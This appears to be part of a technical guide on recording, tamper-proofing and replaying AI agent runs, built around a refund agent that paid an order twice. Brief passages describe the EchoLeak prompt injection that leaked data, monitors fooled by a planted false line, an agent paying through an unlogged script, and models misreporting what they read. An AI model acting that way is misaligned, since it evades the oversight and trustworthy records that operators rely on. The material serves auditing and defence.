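If the shop compares its payments with its orders every hour, it will find that order 1057, the one refunded on Tuesday, has two payments. To explain why, an investigator needs to know what the agent did, what information it had, who had authorised the payment, and which model and instructions were in use. It is usually too late to start recording this once someone has found the error.

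tianpan.co's *The Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes what a team typically finds when it opens its logs after a first serious error. The logs list the tools that the agent called but cut off the arguments, and they contain only the user's latest message. Nobody can tell which version of the model ran, because the provider moved the model's name to a newer version two weeks earlier. The standing instructions came from a separate service that kept no old copies. The tool result that led to the error was too long for a line of the log. This is one practitioner's sketch and not a survey, but any of these gaps could leave an investigator guessing.

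### From questions to fields

Each question calls for different fields in the log.

| Question | What to record | In Tuesday's refund |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | Every tool call with its full arguments, raw result and time | Two payment calls, the first ending in a timeout |
| What information did it have? | The complete model input and output, and every memory entry or file read | "Retry until confirmed", saved on Monday |
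| Who authorised it? | The user, the agent, the account it used, and each approval | Approval for one refund, used twice |
| Which version was it? | Model, harness, instructions, settings and tool permissions | Instructions that didn't mention timeouts |
| What is it connected to? | The run that started it, any runs it started, and everything it wrote | A stored run that later agents may imitate |

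The log has to record both the raw tool result and the text that the model received, because the harness may shorten the result before passing it on. Suppose the payment service returned "timeout, request may still be in progress" and the harness gave the model only "timeout". Any resulting error would be mostly the harness's fault, but a log with only the shorter text would make it look like the model's.

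Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, recommend recording the prompt, model version, settings and tool permissions before a run starts, and keeping them fixed until it ends. The log must also contain the model's output, because these details aren't enough to regenerate it if it is lost. Even with settings meant to remove randomness, a model may answer the same input differently, partly because of rounding effects and the way the provider groups requests. Mandl and colleagues also keep the result of the final check on whether to accept the agent's work, so that an auditor can see why bad work was accepted.

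A log should record more about an approval than a yes or no. In *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) point out that an agent can use one approval several times when it retries an action or resumes after a crash. The harness should count each use and store the count outside the model's input. It would also help to record what the approver saw. If the screen showed only "Refund €80?", the approver could not have known that this was the second payment.

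Agent logs often lack timestamps and approvals. Kekatos and colleagues, cited by Shah and Kathrotia, ran an automated monitor on existing agent trajectories. The logs rarely included approvals and never timestamps. The monitor caught most of the attacks but also flagged 29.3% of the harmless runs, because it lacked the records that would have cleared them.

### Matching the evidence to the cause

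Ezell and colleagues start from the possible causes of an incident and work out what evidence each would leave. They distinguish three kinds of cause:

- System factors are part of how the developer built the agent, such as its training data, training methods, standing instructions and harness.
- Contextual factors belong to the particular case, such as an ambiguous task, a broken tool or a misleading web page.
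- Cognitive errors are failures to notice information, understand it, choose a sensible action or carry it out properly. The term describes flaws in the agent's behaviour and doesn't assume a human-like mind.

One incident can involve all three. In the shop, the lost reply was a contextual factor, treating a timeout as a failed payment was an error of understanding, and instructions that never mentioned timeouts were a system factor. Each would need a different repair, so it's worth looking for the other two after finding one.

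Investigators often can't determine the cause of a failure from public information. Ezell and colleagues discuss EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported and Microsoft fixed. A malicious email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal private data. The model may have mistaken the instructions for a request from the user, or recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. To tell which, investigators would need the email, the prompts at each stage, the outputs and the model's written reasoning. The reasoning is imperfect evidence because it doesn't always match how the model reached its answer.

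Ezell and colleagues ask for less in an incident report than in the developer's own files. A report should give the exact model and system version, basic information about the tools, and relevant parts of the activity log with sensitive material removed. Developers and deployers (the organisations that put an agent to use) should retain much more, in case an investigator asks for it:

- complete inputs and outputs for the model and for the other components, such as filters and the code that interprets the model's replies;
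- timestamps, anonymised user and session identifiers, and identifiers for the model or component involved;
- a change log for each new model version, covering changes to training and to the harness;
- what the agent tried to do with each tool, what came back, any errors, and how the agent got access;
- the state of the tool before, during and after the agent used it.

The last item is easy to overlook. A transcript might show that a shopping agent pressed "Pay", but not that the cart still held a product from the day before.

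### Traces and spans

Many companies already monitor ordinary software with traces. A span is the record of one operation, with a name, a start and end time, and details such as the model used. A trace is the set of spans that belong to one request, and each span except the first names its parent. Tuesday's refund might look like this:

```
invoke_agent refund-agent     09:14:00–09:14:41
  chat <model>                09:14:00–09:14:02
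  execute_tool pay            09:14:02–09:14:32  timeout
  chat <model>                09:14:32–09:14:35
  execute_tool pay            09:14:35–09:14:36  confirmed
  chat <model>                09:14:36–09:14:41
```

If the refund agent had started a second agent, that agent's spans would appear under the call that started it. Parent links don't show when one run influences another through memory. Tuesday's agent read a note that Monday's agent wrote, but Monday's agent didn't start Tuesday's run, so the two runs form separate traces. Both traces need to include the note's identifier so that they can be connected.

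Monitoring tools can exchange traces more easily if they use the same names. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes shared names called "semantic conventions", including a set for generative AI. For example, *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends naming a model call after the operation and the requested model. According to Greptime (2026), successive versions have added tool definitions, retrieval, reasoning tokens, and calls made through MCP, a common protocol for connecting models to tools.

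The conventions are unfinished, so attribute names can still change. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026. On 21 August they still had the status "Development", and the new repository had no official release. Version 1.37 replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, so a search for the new name alone would miss older records. A team that adopts the conventions now should store the version number with each trace.

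A tracing tool also may not save the text an auditor needs. OpenObserve, which sells monitoring software, notes that explaining a bad reply usually requires the prompt and the reply, but that standard conventions don't capture such sensitive data by default. A shop could have complete timings for Tuesday's refund and still not know that the agent had read the rule about retrying.

### What happens between tool calls

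Even with full arguments and results, a list of tool calls leaves out much of what the harness does. Shah and Kathrotia divide an agent's state among four places: the model's current input, the full history of the run, the memory that persists between runs, and the outside environment. They call each movement between these places, or from one agent to another, a state transfer. There are eight kinds:

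- observation, which brings a tool result or web page into the model's input;
- context assembly, which loads instructions, tool descriptions and memories;
- compaction, which shortens the history;
- a memory write;
- consolidation, which merges stored memories;
- an action on the environment;
- rollback, which restores an earlier state;
- delegation, which gives a task to another agent.

A tool-call log records actions and perhaps observations. Errors in the other transfers can change what the agent does without producing a tool call that looks suspicious at the time.

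Compaction, for instance, can remove a rule that the user set. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which compaction methods kept only 17% of such constraints on average. Suppose a manager tells the refund agent to ask before paying any order twice, and the harness drops this instruction when it shortens the history. The tool-call log would show two payments but no sign that the agent had been told to ask before making the second. A record of compaction would list the constraints before and after, making the missing one easy to find.

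Consolidation can make a memory seem more authoritative than its source. If a customer writes "your manager approved this refund", a summary might keep "manager approved refund" and omit that only the customer said so. In another study that Shah and Kathrotia cite, this kind of loss occurred in 48 of 49 combinations of model and memory system, and labelling each memory with its source's authority eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

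Rollback can restore only part of the state. Model servers often keep intermediate calculations from earlier text so that they don't have to process it again. If the harness abandons a line of work and deletes it from the history, the server may still use the old calculations. In 25 of 63 audited cases, this changed a later decision even though the deleted text was no longer in the request. Rebuilding the stored calculations fixed every case. Shah and Kathrotia expect the problem mainly in sessions where the server keeps its state after a run abandons a branch, so many agents probably never encounter it.

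Researchers have proposed that the harness write a record at every transfer. Each record would identify the inputs and outputs, their sources, the component responsible, any approval, and the checks the harness ran. They tested the idea by building a recorder and running it on 240 multi-step trajectories. Half were normal, and the other half each contained one of six kinds of planted fault, including a dropped constraint, a reused approval and an incomplete rollback.

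| Records available | Faulty runs detected | Normal runs wrongly flagged | Faulty step identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Spans in the OpenTelemetry style | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| State transfers, without model-based checks | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| State transfers, with all checks | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

These figures make the method look better than it would in ordinary use. Shah and Kathrotia chose the faults and designed the records to capture them, and most of the faults were of a kind that tool-call logs don't record. A tool-call log would do much better on a plain double payment. The results from removing fields from the records are more useful. Without the links between inputs and outputs, the share of faulty steps identified fell from 98.3% to 48.3%. It fell to 65.0% without approvals and server identifiers, and to 83.3% without a record of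 what each rewrite had changed. A team that can't record everything might start with the links.

Most of the checks need no model. For example, the harness can compare order numbers before and after compaction, or confirm that a helper agent received no more permissions than the agent that started it. A model is needed to check whether a summary has kept a constraint in different words. This requires an extra call, and malicious text in the history could mislead the model, so the log should also include the check's prompt and the model's answer.

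### Computing the state from the log

In event sourcing, the log is the primary record, and the software computes the current state from it. The software changes the state only by adding events to the log. Most software instead keeps the current state in a database and produces the log as a by-product.

The shop's shared memory shows the difference. Suppose its log contains these events:

1. Monday: create the rule "Retry until confirmed."
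2. Wednesday: add the condition "if the service accepts an idempotency key."
3. Friday: delete the rule.

On Saturday, an ordinary memory database would contain no such rule, and an auditor might wonder why the agent paid twice. With an event log, the auditor can apply only the events up to Tuesday and recover that day's memory, which had the rule but not the condition.

Nakajima built an agent system, ActiveGraph, on this principle. Its log holds model calls, tool calls, results and changes to the agent's own rules. Each event has an identifier, a type, its contents, a timestamp, the person or component that produced it, and usually a pointer to the event that triggered it. In a sample run that researched three companies as possible investments, the system made 103 model calls and 48 tool calls and logged 671 events. A reader can follow the links from a claim in a final memo back to the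 supporting document and to the model call that produced the claim. The same log can be used to replay the run.

A pointer to the triggering event doesn't fully explain a mistake. It might show that a customer's request triggered the model call, but the input to that call also included instructions, memories and earlier results, any of which could have caused the mistake. The state computed from the log also leaves out any change that wasn't logged. If a member of staff changes a rule in the memory file by hand, replaying the log will reproduce the old rule, and the auditor will wrongly conclude that the agent read it.

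### Detecting later edits

Someone who wants to hide a mistake might change the log. A hash chain can reveal this. A hash function H turns any text into a short fingerprint, and even a small change to the text gives a completely different one. In a hash chain, the fingerprint of each entry also depends on the fingerprint before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), event i)

The first entry uses an agreed starting value, h(0). The fingerprints below are invented and shortened to four characters. SHA-256, a common function for computing fingerprints, produces 64 characters.

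| i | Event | h(i) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:14:02, pay €80 for order 1057 | `a41c` |
| 2 | 09:14:32, timeout, result unknown | `7be0` |
| 3 | 09:14:35, pay €80 for order 1057 | `d953` |

Suppose someone changes entry 2 to "payment declined", which would make the second payment look justified. An auditor recomputes the fingerprint from `a41c` and the new text and gets `19f2`, which doesn't match the stored `7be0`. If the person also replaces `7be0` with `19f2`, entry 3 no longer matches, because `d953` was computed using `7be0`.

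The editor could also recompute entry 3, making the whole chain consistent again. The auditor could detect this only with a copy of `d953` kept where the editor couldn't reach it. With that copy, the auditor could also tell if someone had cut entry 3 off the end. The shop could keep such copies by sending the latest fingerprint to its accountant every hour. Shah and Kathrotia describe a system by Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner that can publish its fingerprints on a public ledger. In tests on artificial logs, the system detected edited, deleted and reordered entries, and it added about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event.

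A hash chain protects an entry only after the harness has written it. If the harness wrongly records "approved by staff", the false entry still gets a valid fingerprint. An unlogged event also leaves no gap in the chain. If the refund agent found the payment password and sent a payment through a shell script that the harness didn't log, the three entries above would still form a valid chain. Shah and Kathrotia assume an honest harness and an operator who can't rewrite the store, and they list unlogged channels as an open problem.

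The harness should write the log and keep it where the agent can't change it, because the model may misreport what it read or why it acted. Text from a tool can be just as misleading. In Kekatos and colleagues' study, one monitor looked for statements about where information came from. When an attacker planted a single false line, the monitor missed most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Linking each result to the call that produced it solved this, because the harness has its own record of the calls it made.

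### A log on the other side

The system the agent acts on should therefore keep its own log. The payment service records every payment that reaches it, whether the request came through the harness or from a script. It also records events the agent never sees, such as a refund that goes through after the run has ended. The Philadelphia police likewise found the false tip in their own website's records.

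An auditor can compare the two logs in both directions. A payment in the service's ledger with no matching tool call suggests that the payment was made outside the harness. A tool call that the harness logged as successful, with no matching payment in the ledger, suggests a false confirmation or a payment that was later reversed. The auditor needs other evidence to find errors that appear the same way in both logs, such as a refund to the wrong customer.

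The harness's log is much easier to compare with the service's log if both contain the same identifier. The harness could send its run identifier or idempotency key with each request, and the service could store it. Without a shared identifier, the auditor has to match payments by amount and time, which fails if two agents each refund €80 in the same minute. The two systems' clocks may also differ by a few seconds, enough to make a reply seem to arrive before its request.

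The second log adds little if one account can change both logs. The refund agent needs permission to request payments and perhaps to read the ledger, but not to edit it.

### Storage, personal data and secrets

Text takes little space to store if the harness saves each part only once. Suppose a run has 100 steps, and each adds 8 kilobytes to the history. The harness resends the history at every step, so saving every input in full would take 8 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) kilobytes, or about 40 megabytes. Saving each new part once takes 0.8 megabytes. The record of each model call can then list the parts it used, in order, which also preserves the model's input before and after a compaction.

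The records of state transfers are smaller still, averaging 524 bytes in Shah and Kathrotia's test, and writing one typically took between 12 and 82 microseconds. The shop's 50 agents take 14,400 actions a day, so one record for each action would add about 7.5 megabytes a day. For a run with a thousand transfers, Shah and Kathrotia estimate that the text records would take half a megabyte, but screenshots of every screen would take hundreds of megabytes or more. The harness often has to save those screenshots, because a web page may have changed by the time an auditor wants to see it.

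Privacy is usually a harder problem than storage. A complete log of the refund agent would contain customers' names, addresses, complaints and bank details, and perhaps the password for the payment service. It would put all of this in one place, where a thief or a curious employee could read it.

Secrets such as passwords are the easiest to handle. An auditor needs to know which account the agent used but not its password, so the harness can replace the password with a label such as "payment account 3". It should do this before saving the entry, because backups and search indexes may soon contain copies.

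Personal data is harder to handle because it may be the evidence. If the agent sent a refund to the wrong bank account, a log with every account number blacked out would hide the mistake. Shah and Kathrotia suggest replacing fixed identifiers with keyed hashes, which are codes computed from the text and a secret key. The same account number always gives the same code, so an auditor can see that two payments went to different accounts without reading either number. An ordinary hash would protect the numbers less, because anyone with a list of possible account numbers could hash them all and look for a match.

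Some text has to stay readable, including the customer's request and the agent's reasoning. The harness can keep this text in an encrypted store with limited access and put only a keyed hash of it in the main log. If a customer asks the shop to erase a complaint, the shop can delete the text without breaking the hash chain, because the chain contains only the hash. The auditor can still see that a message existed but can no longer read it.

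How long to keep a log depends on how long errors take to surface. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after a detected violation. They recommend that developers similarly keep everything for an initial period and extend it if an investigation needs more time. They also suggest longer periods for riskier uses, such as agents that can spend a user's money. Thirty days would have been too short for every Anthropic incident whose detection delay appears in the previous section. Logs can need to be kept even longer when an agent stores memories. Shah and Kathrotia argue that the record of the part of a run that produced a stored memory should be kept as long as the memory itself, since otherwise nobody can trace its origin.

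Some customers don't want the provider to keep any of their data. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic offered approved customers agreements not to store inputs and outputs by default. Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may be impossible in such cases, and suggest that strict eligibility rules could at least reduce misuse. A customer that runs its own harness can still keep a log. But a provider investigating a fault in the model would depend on customers to share their logs, and might not notice that the same error had occurred at many companies.

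### Logging duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires logs for high-risk AI systems, a category that includes many systems used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The requirement would probably cover an agent that screens job applicants but not the shop's refund agent.

According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs have to help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its release, and oversee its operation. The article lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, which includes recognising faces from a distance. Those systems must record when each use began and ended, the database they searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.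 The appliedAI Institute notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data other high-risk systems should record. A company might therefore meet the requirement with a log that leaves out memory reads or compaction.

Articles 19 and 26(6) govern how long companies must keep the logs. *Article 19* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires providers, the companies that supply a system, to keep the automatically generated logs they control for at least six months. *Article 26* (European Commission) sets the same minimum for deployers. It also requires the period to suit the system's purpose, so six months may not be enough, and allows other laws, especially on data protection, to override it. Financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial services law already requires.

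None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment and credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. Systems on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

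Even then, six months could be too short. Anthropic took at least that long to recognise the break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. A company that deleted its logs as soon as the law allowed might no longer have had the relevant ones.

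## Replaying a run from its recorded responses

If the shop still has a full log of Tuesday's refund, a developer can run the harness again, stop it at any step and see exactly what text the model received. But most of the run's inputs came from outside the harness, and the model, the payment service and the clock might all return different responses today. Replay avoids this by giving the harness the recorded responses instead of requesting new ones.

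### Record and replay in ordinary software

Programmers had this problem long before agents existed. A browser might crash only when two events happen in an unusual order, then run normally when a developer looks for the fault. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) describes rr, a debugger that began at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. It relies on a processor nearly always doing the same thing when given the same inputs. While a program runs, rr records everything that reaches it from outside, mainly the operating system's responses (such as the time or the contents of a file) and the exact moment of each interruption. To replay the run, rr executes the program's own code again and supplies the recorded responses at the same points, without repeating the file operations.

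A single missing input could make the replay diverge from the original run. Runs can also differ when two threads change the same memory at once, so rr lets only one thread run at a time. Recording and replay took less than twice the normal time for programs with little parallelism, but highly parallel programs slow down much more.

Durable workflow systems use the same idea to recover from crashes. In Temporal, for example, a programmer writes a business process as ordinary code, and the system saves the result of each step in an event history. After a crash, the code restarts from the beginning and receives the saved results until it reaches the point where it stopped. Steps that deal with the outside world, including calls to language models, don't run again if their results are in the history. The rest of the code must make the same decisions each time, so it can't read the clock or generate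 a random number directly. Temporal supplies recorded values for those too.

An agent divides in the same way into the harness, which is ordinary code and can mostly be made repeatable, and the model and tools outside it. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) treats the model call as the one varying input that can't be eliminated, and records its output.

### Looking up a stored response

To replay a run, a program intercepts each call that the harness makes to the model or a tool. It then does the following:

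1. It puts the request into a standard form, for example by sorting its fields, so that trivial differences disappear.
2. It computes a hash of that form.
3. It searches the log for a request with the same hash.
4. If it finds one, it returns the stored response, and nothing goes to the real model or tool.
5. If it finds none, it either stops with an error or makes the call live.

In ActiveGraph, Nakajima's event-sourced agent system, the hash of a model call covers the standing instructions, the messages, the model's name, the tool definitions and the required output format. Changing any of these changes the hash.

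If the harness writes the current time into the instructions, no request will match during replay unless the harness uses the recorded time or the standard form omits the time from the hash. Leaving out too much is worse, because the replay can then use the wrong response without raising an error. For example, if the hash omits order numbers, the refund for order 1057 might receive the response meant for order 1058.

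### Tuesday's refund, step by step

A log of Tuesday's refund might contain the five calls below. The hashes are invented and shortened.

| Step | Time | Request | Hash | Stored response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:14:00 | Model: instructions, Monday's note, the refund task | `3f0a` | Pay €80 for order 1057 |
| 2 | 09:14:02 | Payment tool: €80, order 1057 | `b72e` | Timeout after 30 seconds |
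| 3 | 09:14:32 | Model: everything so far | `91cd` | Pay €80 for order 1057 |
| 4 | 09:14:35 | Payment tool: €80, order 1057 | `b72e` | Confirmed |
| 5 | 09:14:36 | Model: everything so far | `e604` | Refund completed |

Suppose the shop also saved the payment service's log, which lists one payment of €80 for order 1057 at 09:14:04 and another at 09:14:35.

At step 1, the harness builds the first input from the saved instructions, note and task. The input's hash is `3f0a`, so the replay program returns the stored response, and the harness prepares a payment. At step 2, the program returns the timeout without waiting 30 seconds or moving any money. The harness adds the timeout to the history and sends the longer input at step 3. This input's hash matches `91cd` only if everything before it came out exactly as it did on Tuesday. The program then returns the stored response, which is an instruction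 to pay again.

Nakajima identifies a tool response by the tool's name and a hash of its arguments. The second payment has the same amount and order number as the first, so the hashes match and this method wouldn't distinguish the two logged responses. If the program returned the confirmation at step 2, the model's next input would contain a confirmation that it never saw on Tuesday. The replay would then either stop or call the live model, which would probably report the refund as done. Either way, the replay would not include the double payment.

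The program therefore has to track the order of the calls as well. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) numbers the calls to each tool, so the timeout belongs to the first payment call and the confirmation to the second. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SymTrace, a replay system for groups of agents, which checks both the position of a call and its contents.

The developer compares the replay with the payment service's log and finds that the first payment had succeeded by 09:14:04, 28 seconds before the agent saw the timeout. Looking up the order in an up-to-date ledger at step 3 would therefore have prevented the second payment.

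Without the payment service's record, the replay would still reproduce all five steps, but the developer couldn't tell from it whether the first payment went through immediately or was still in transit at step 3, so a lookup then would have missed it. Repeating the replay wouldn't help, because step 2 always returns the same stored timeout. *Proof of Execution* (2026) states that replay is faithful only to the recorded context and guarantees nothing about the outside world.

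### When a request has no match

ActiveGraph offers two kinds of replay. In strict replay, it runs the agent's code again, compares each new event with the recorded one and stops at the first difference. In permissive replay, which is the default when someone loads a run, it reuses the recorded responses that match and makes live calls for the rest.

Suppose a developer adds a line about timeouts to the refund agent's instructions on Wednesday and then replays Tuesday's run. A strict replay stops at step 1 because the instructions are part of the hash. A permissive replay sends the new input to the live model, which might do something else. This helps test the change, but the result is partly a new run, so it is poor evidence of what happened on Tuesday. Permissive replay can also miss faults in the agent's code. Nakajima notes that a function that reads the clock directly passes a permissive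 replay but fails a strict one.

Nakajima reports that two runs of ActiveGraph's investment research demo produce byte-identical logs. Every model and tool response in the demo comes from prepared files, so this tests the code around the model and provides little evidence of how well a recording of a live agent would replay.

*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a recorder that is strict by default and also checks for recorded responses that the replay never used. If a changed harness stopped after step 3, all its requests would match, but two stored responses would be left over. Without this check, the replay would look like a success.

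An improved agent may also ask for information that the old one never requested. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) points out that a fixed list of responses isn't enough in that case, and that the experiment needs a rule for calls that match no recorded response. If the new refund agent asked for a list of payments before retrying, Tuesday's log would contain no response to that request. The developer could write one from the payment service's log, or let the agent query a test copy of the service.

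### Running only part of the recording live

Chawla and Koul's tool, Chronicle, lets the developer choose which calls use recorded responses and which run live with new code. In the simplest arrangement, which they call cut-point replay, calls before a chosen step use recorded responses and everything after it runs live.

Suppose the shop changes its payment tool to refuse a second payment while the first is unresolved. To test the change, the developer takes steps 1 to 3 from Tuesday's record and runs step 4 live against a test copy of the payment service that already contains the first payment. The new code receives the same request that caused the double payment, and it passes the test if it refuses. Taking all five steps from the record would not test the change, because step 4 would return Tuesday's confirmation without running the new code.

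Chawla and Koul tried the method on six small incidents, including a refund whose amount came from the order number and an email that went to too many people. In another incident, an agent asked to sell about $1,000 worth of shares sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. In all six cases, the cut-point tests failed on the faulty code and passed on the corrected code. Tests that took every step from the record failed on both versions.

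They then made 192 small changes to the corrected tools, such as replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to", to see which the tests would catch. Cut-point tests caught 51, and tests that took every step from the record caught none. Of the other 141 changes, 110 made no difference for the recorded input, and 31 altered only details such as a status label, and the tool still blocked the action. So the cut-point tests caught every change that would have let the recorded mistake happen again. But each recording tests only one input, and a check that works for an €80 refund might still fail for a refund in another currency.

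Recording added 23 microseconds per call, or 0.008% of a model call that takes 300 milliseconds. Twenty full replays of the incidents gave the same results each time and made no model calls. However, these were tests of the mechanism. Each incident had only three steps, Chawla and Koul wrote the incidents, fixes and tests together, and a stand-in that always gave the same answer replaced the model.

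Chronicle also can't yet reproduce an exception, and many programs report a timeout by raising one. Tuesday's run would replay correctly only if the payment tool had returned the timeout as an ordinary result.

### Running the task again without a recording

A developer without a usable recording might give the agent the same task again. Luan and colleagues tested this on 536 failed runs by groups of agents on web tasks. Restarting each task from the beginning reproduced the same failure in 68.0% of attempts. When SymTrace replayed the recorded steps up to the failure and let the agents continue live from there, the failure recurred in 80.8% of attempts.

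The replayed steps matched the originals every time, so the remaining differences arose in the live part. Most replays covered only two or three steps, and for those the advantage over a full rerun was about 10 percentage points, compared with about 26 points for replays of at least nine steps. Language models judged whether two failures were the same. A manual check of 72 judgments suggested that at least 3% were wrong, which is small compared with these gains.

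Luan and colleagues also repeated 54 successful runs three times each, and 85 of the 162 repeats failed. So if the shop reran Tuesday's refund and the agent paid only once, that would be weak evidence that anyone had fixed the problem.

Some of the variation came from outside the agent. In one case, Wikipedia's API had answered a request in the original run but rejected it in the replay with a "too many requests" error. The model's answers also varied, although Luan and colleagues had used the setting that is supposed to make them repeatable.

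### Why the same input can give a different answer

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software around it normally picks one at random, with more likely tokens picked more often. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so the same input should give the same text. In practice it often doesn't, and Shah notes that some frontier models may not accept a temperature setting.

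The variation starts with rounding. Computers store most of a model's numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits might add 1,000, 230, 4 and 4. If it adds them from left to right, the first two make 1,230. Adding 4 gives 1,234, which rounds back to 1,230, and the same happens with the last 4. If it adds the numbers in pairs, it gets 1,230 and 8, and their sum of 1,238 rounds to 1,240.

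Servers process requests from many users in batches, and the batch size affects how the graphics processors (GPUs) divide up a sum. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four numbers. With only one request, two parts of the GPU each add a pair, so that neither is idle. With four requests, each part adds all the numbers for one request before starting the next. The numbers in the refund agent's request might be the same on both occasions, but the rounding would differ because more people were using the server.

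Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) identified changes in batch size as the main reason why hosted models' answers vary. A server processes requests from several users together, and a user can't control what the others send. The operations used to generate text generally add numbers in a fixed order for a given batch, so a server that received exactly the same set of requests would give the same answers. Many people had instead blamed the unpredictable order in which parallel calculations finish.

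To measure the effect, the lab gave one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

A rounding difference usually doesn't change which token the model picks, because one is well ahead of the others. When two are nearly tied, it can reverse their order, and the model then continues from a different text. For an agent, one token might lead to paying again and the other to checking the ledger. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM-42* that two runs of the same request often agreed for hundreds of tokens, but rarely agreed for long after the first difference.

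### The cost of repeatable answers

To make answers repeatable, Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the small GPU programs called kernels so that they add numbers in the same order for every batch size. With these batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, but the kernels were slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first repeatable version and 42 seconds after some improvement.

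According to *Detent* (2026), vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running models, now have modes of this kind. Estimates of how much these modes slow generation vary widely. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported a slowdown of about 34% for SGLang, against 61.5% for the Thinking Machines version. Zhao and colleagues found that batch-invariant kernels cut the amount of text a server could produce by up to 74%. On one large model, a generation step for 32 requests took 88.4 milliseconds instead of 19.4.

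A single request for a repeatable answer can slow down the other requests a server is handling. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests at once on a server, which produced 931 tokens a second. When one of the 11 needed a repeatable answer, SGLang moved all of them to slower kernels, and the rate fell to 415 tokens a second.

Two methods with less overhead avoid rewriting most of the kernels. Zhao and colleagues pad each batch to a fixed size with dummy entries during text generation, and process each new prompt on its own. This cut the 88.4-millisecond step to 32.6 milliseconds, but it wastes a lot of computation when the server has few requests. Gond and colleagues let the model generate text at full speed, then recheck it in blocks of a fixed size. If the recheck gives a different token, the model goes back to that point and continues from there. More than half of the requests never needed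 this correction, and requests that don't need repeatable answers skip the check.

The latest work suggests that the slowdown from making a model's outputs repeatable is becoming small. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report from a Chinese model developer, describes repeatable kernels with minimal overhead, and *Detent* offers batch-invariant serving at close to normal speed. The lost speed may soon be a minor concern for companies that run their own models.

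The guarantee applies only to a fixed set-up. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) obtained identical results when the GPU type, software versions, number format and division of the model among GPUs all stayed the same. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the number or version of the GPUs could noticeably change the answers. To regenerate Tuesday's response a year later, an auditor would have to recreate the hardware and software set-up that produced it. If the shop rents its model from a provider, it probably can't do that and has to rely on the stored response.

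### Missing records and real side effects

A stored response remains usable after the provider has retired the model that produced it. Any part of the replay that runs live must then use another model, so the results are evidence about the new model. Tools and websites also change. If the payment service now rejects duplicate requests, a live retry would look harmless even though the original retry cost the shop €80 on Tuesday.

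The log may also contain too little to replay. At its lower recording levels, NovaFabric keeps only hashes of some tool results, and the replay program can't recover a result from its hash to return to the agent.

A complete set of files may not be enough to replay a run if nobody can tell how they fit together. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) gave a language model the records of 44 runs in which agents developed trading strategies. When the files were arranged by stage and linked to one another, the model found all the evidence it needed, and every run could be replayed. When the same files were left unarranged, it found 43% of the evidence, and none of the runs could be replayed. The model was limited to a set number of lookups, so a person with more time to search might have found more.

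The greatest danger is that a replay has real effects. A replay program returns stored responses only for the calls it intercepts. In Chronicle, the developer has to mark these calls, and any unmarked call runs live. If the refund agent's harness sends a confirmation email through an unmarked function, each replay will send the customer another email. In permissive replay, a payment request whose description differs slightly from the recorded one might match no stored response and go to the real payment service.

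NovaFabric sorts tools by what they can change and doesn't run the riskier ones live unless the operator allows it. It reports network connections during a replay but doesn't block them. The shop should therefore replay runs on a separate machine that can't reach its real systems and doesn't have the password for its payment account. If some steps need a live model, the machine can have access to that model and nothing else.

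A test copy of the payment service also needs resetting between replays, as *Replayable Financial Agents* recommends for any simulated system that the agent can change. Otherwise the ledger will still contain the first replay's payments when the second begins, and the new payment tool might reject a refund because of them.

A faithful playback shows that the model requested a second payment at step 3, but not why. The program returns the stored response without running the model, so the agent pays twice in every playback, whether or not Monday's note influenced the original response. Removing the note changes the hash, which stops a strict replay. To find out whether the note mattered, the developer has to remove it and run the model again many times, because the model might sometimes have responded differently even with the note in place.

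## Finding the step that caused the failure

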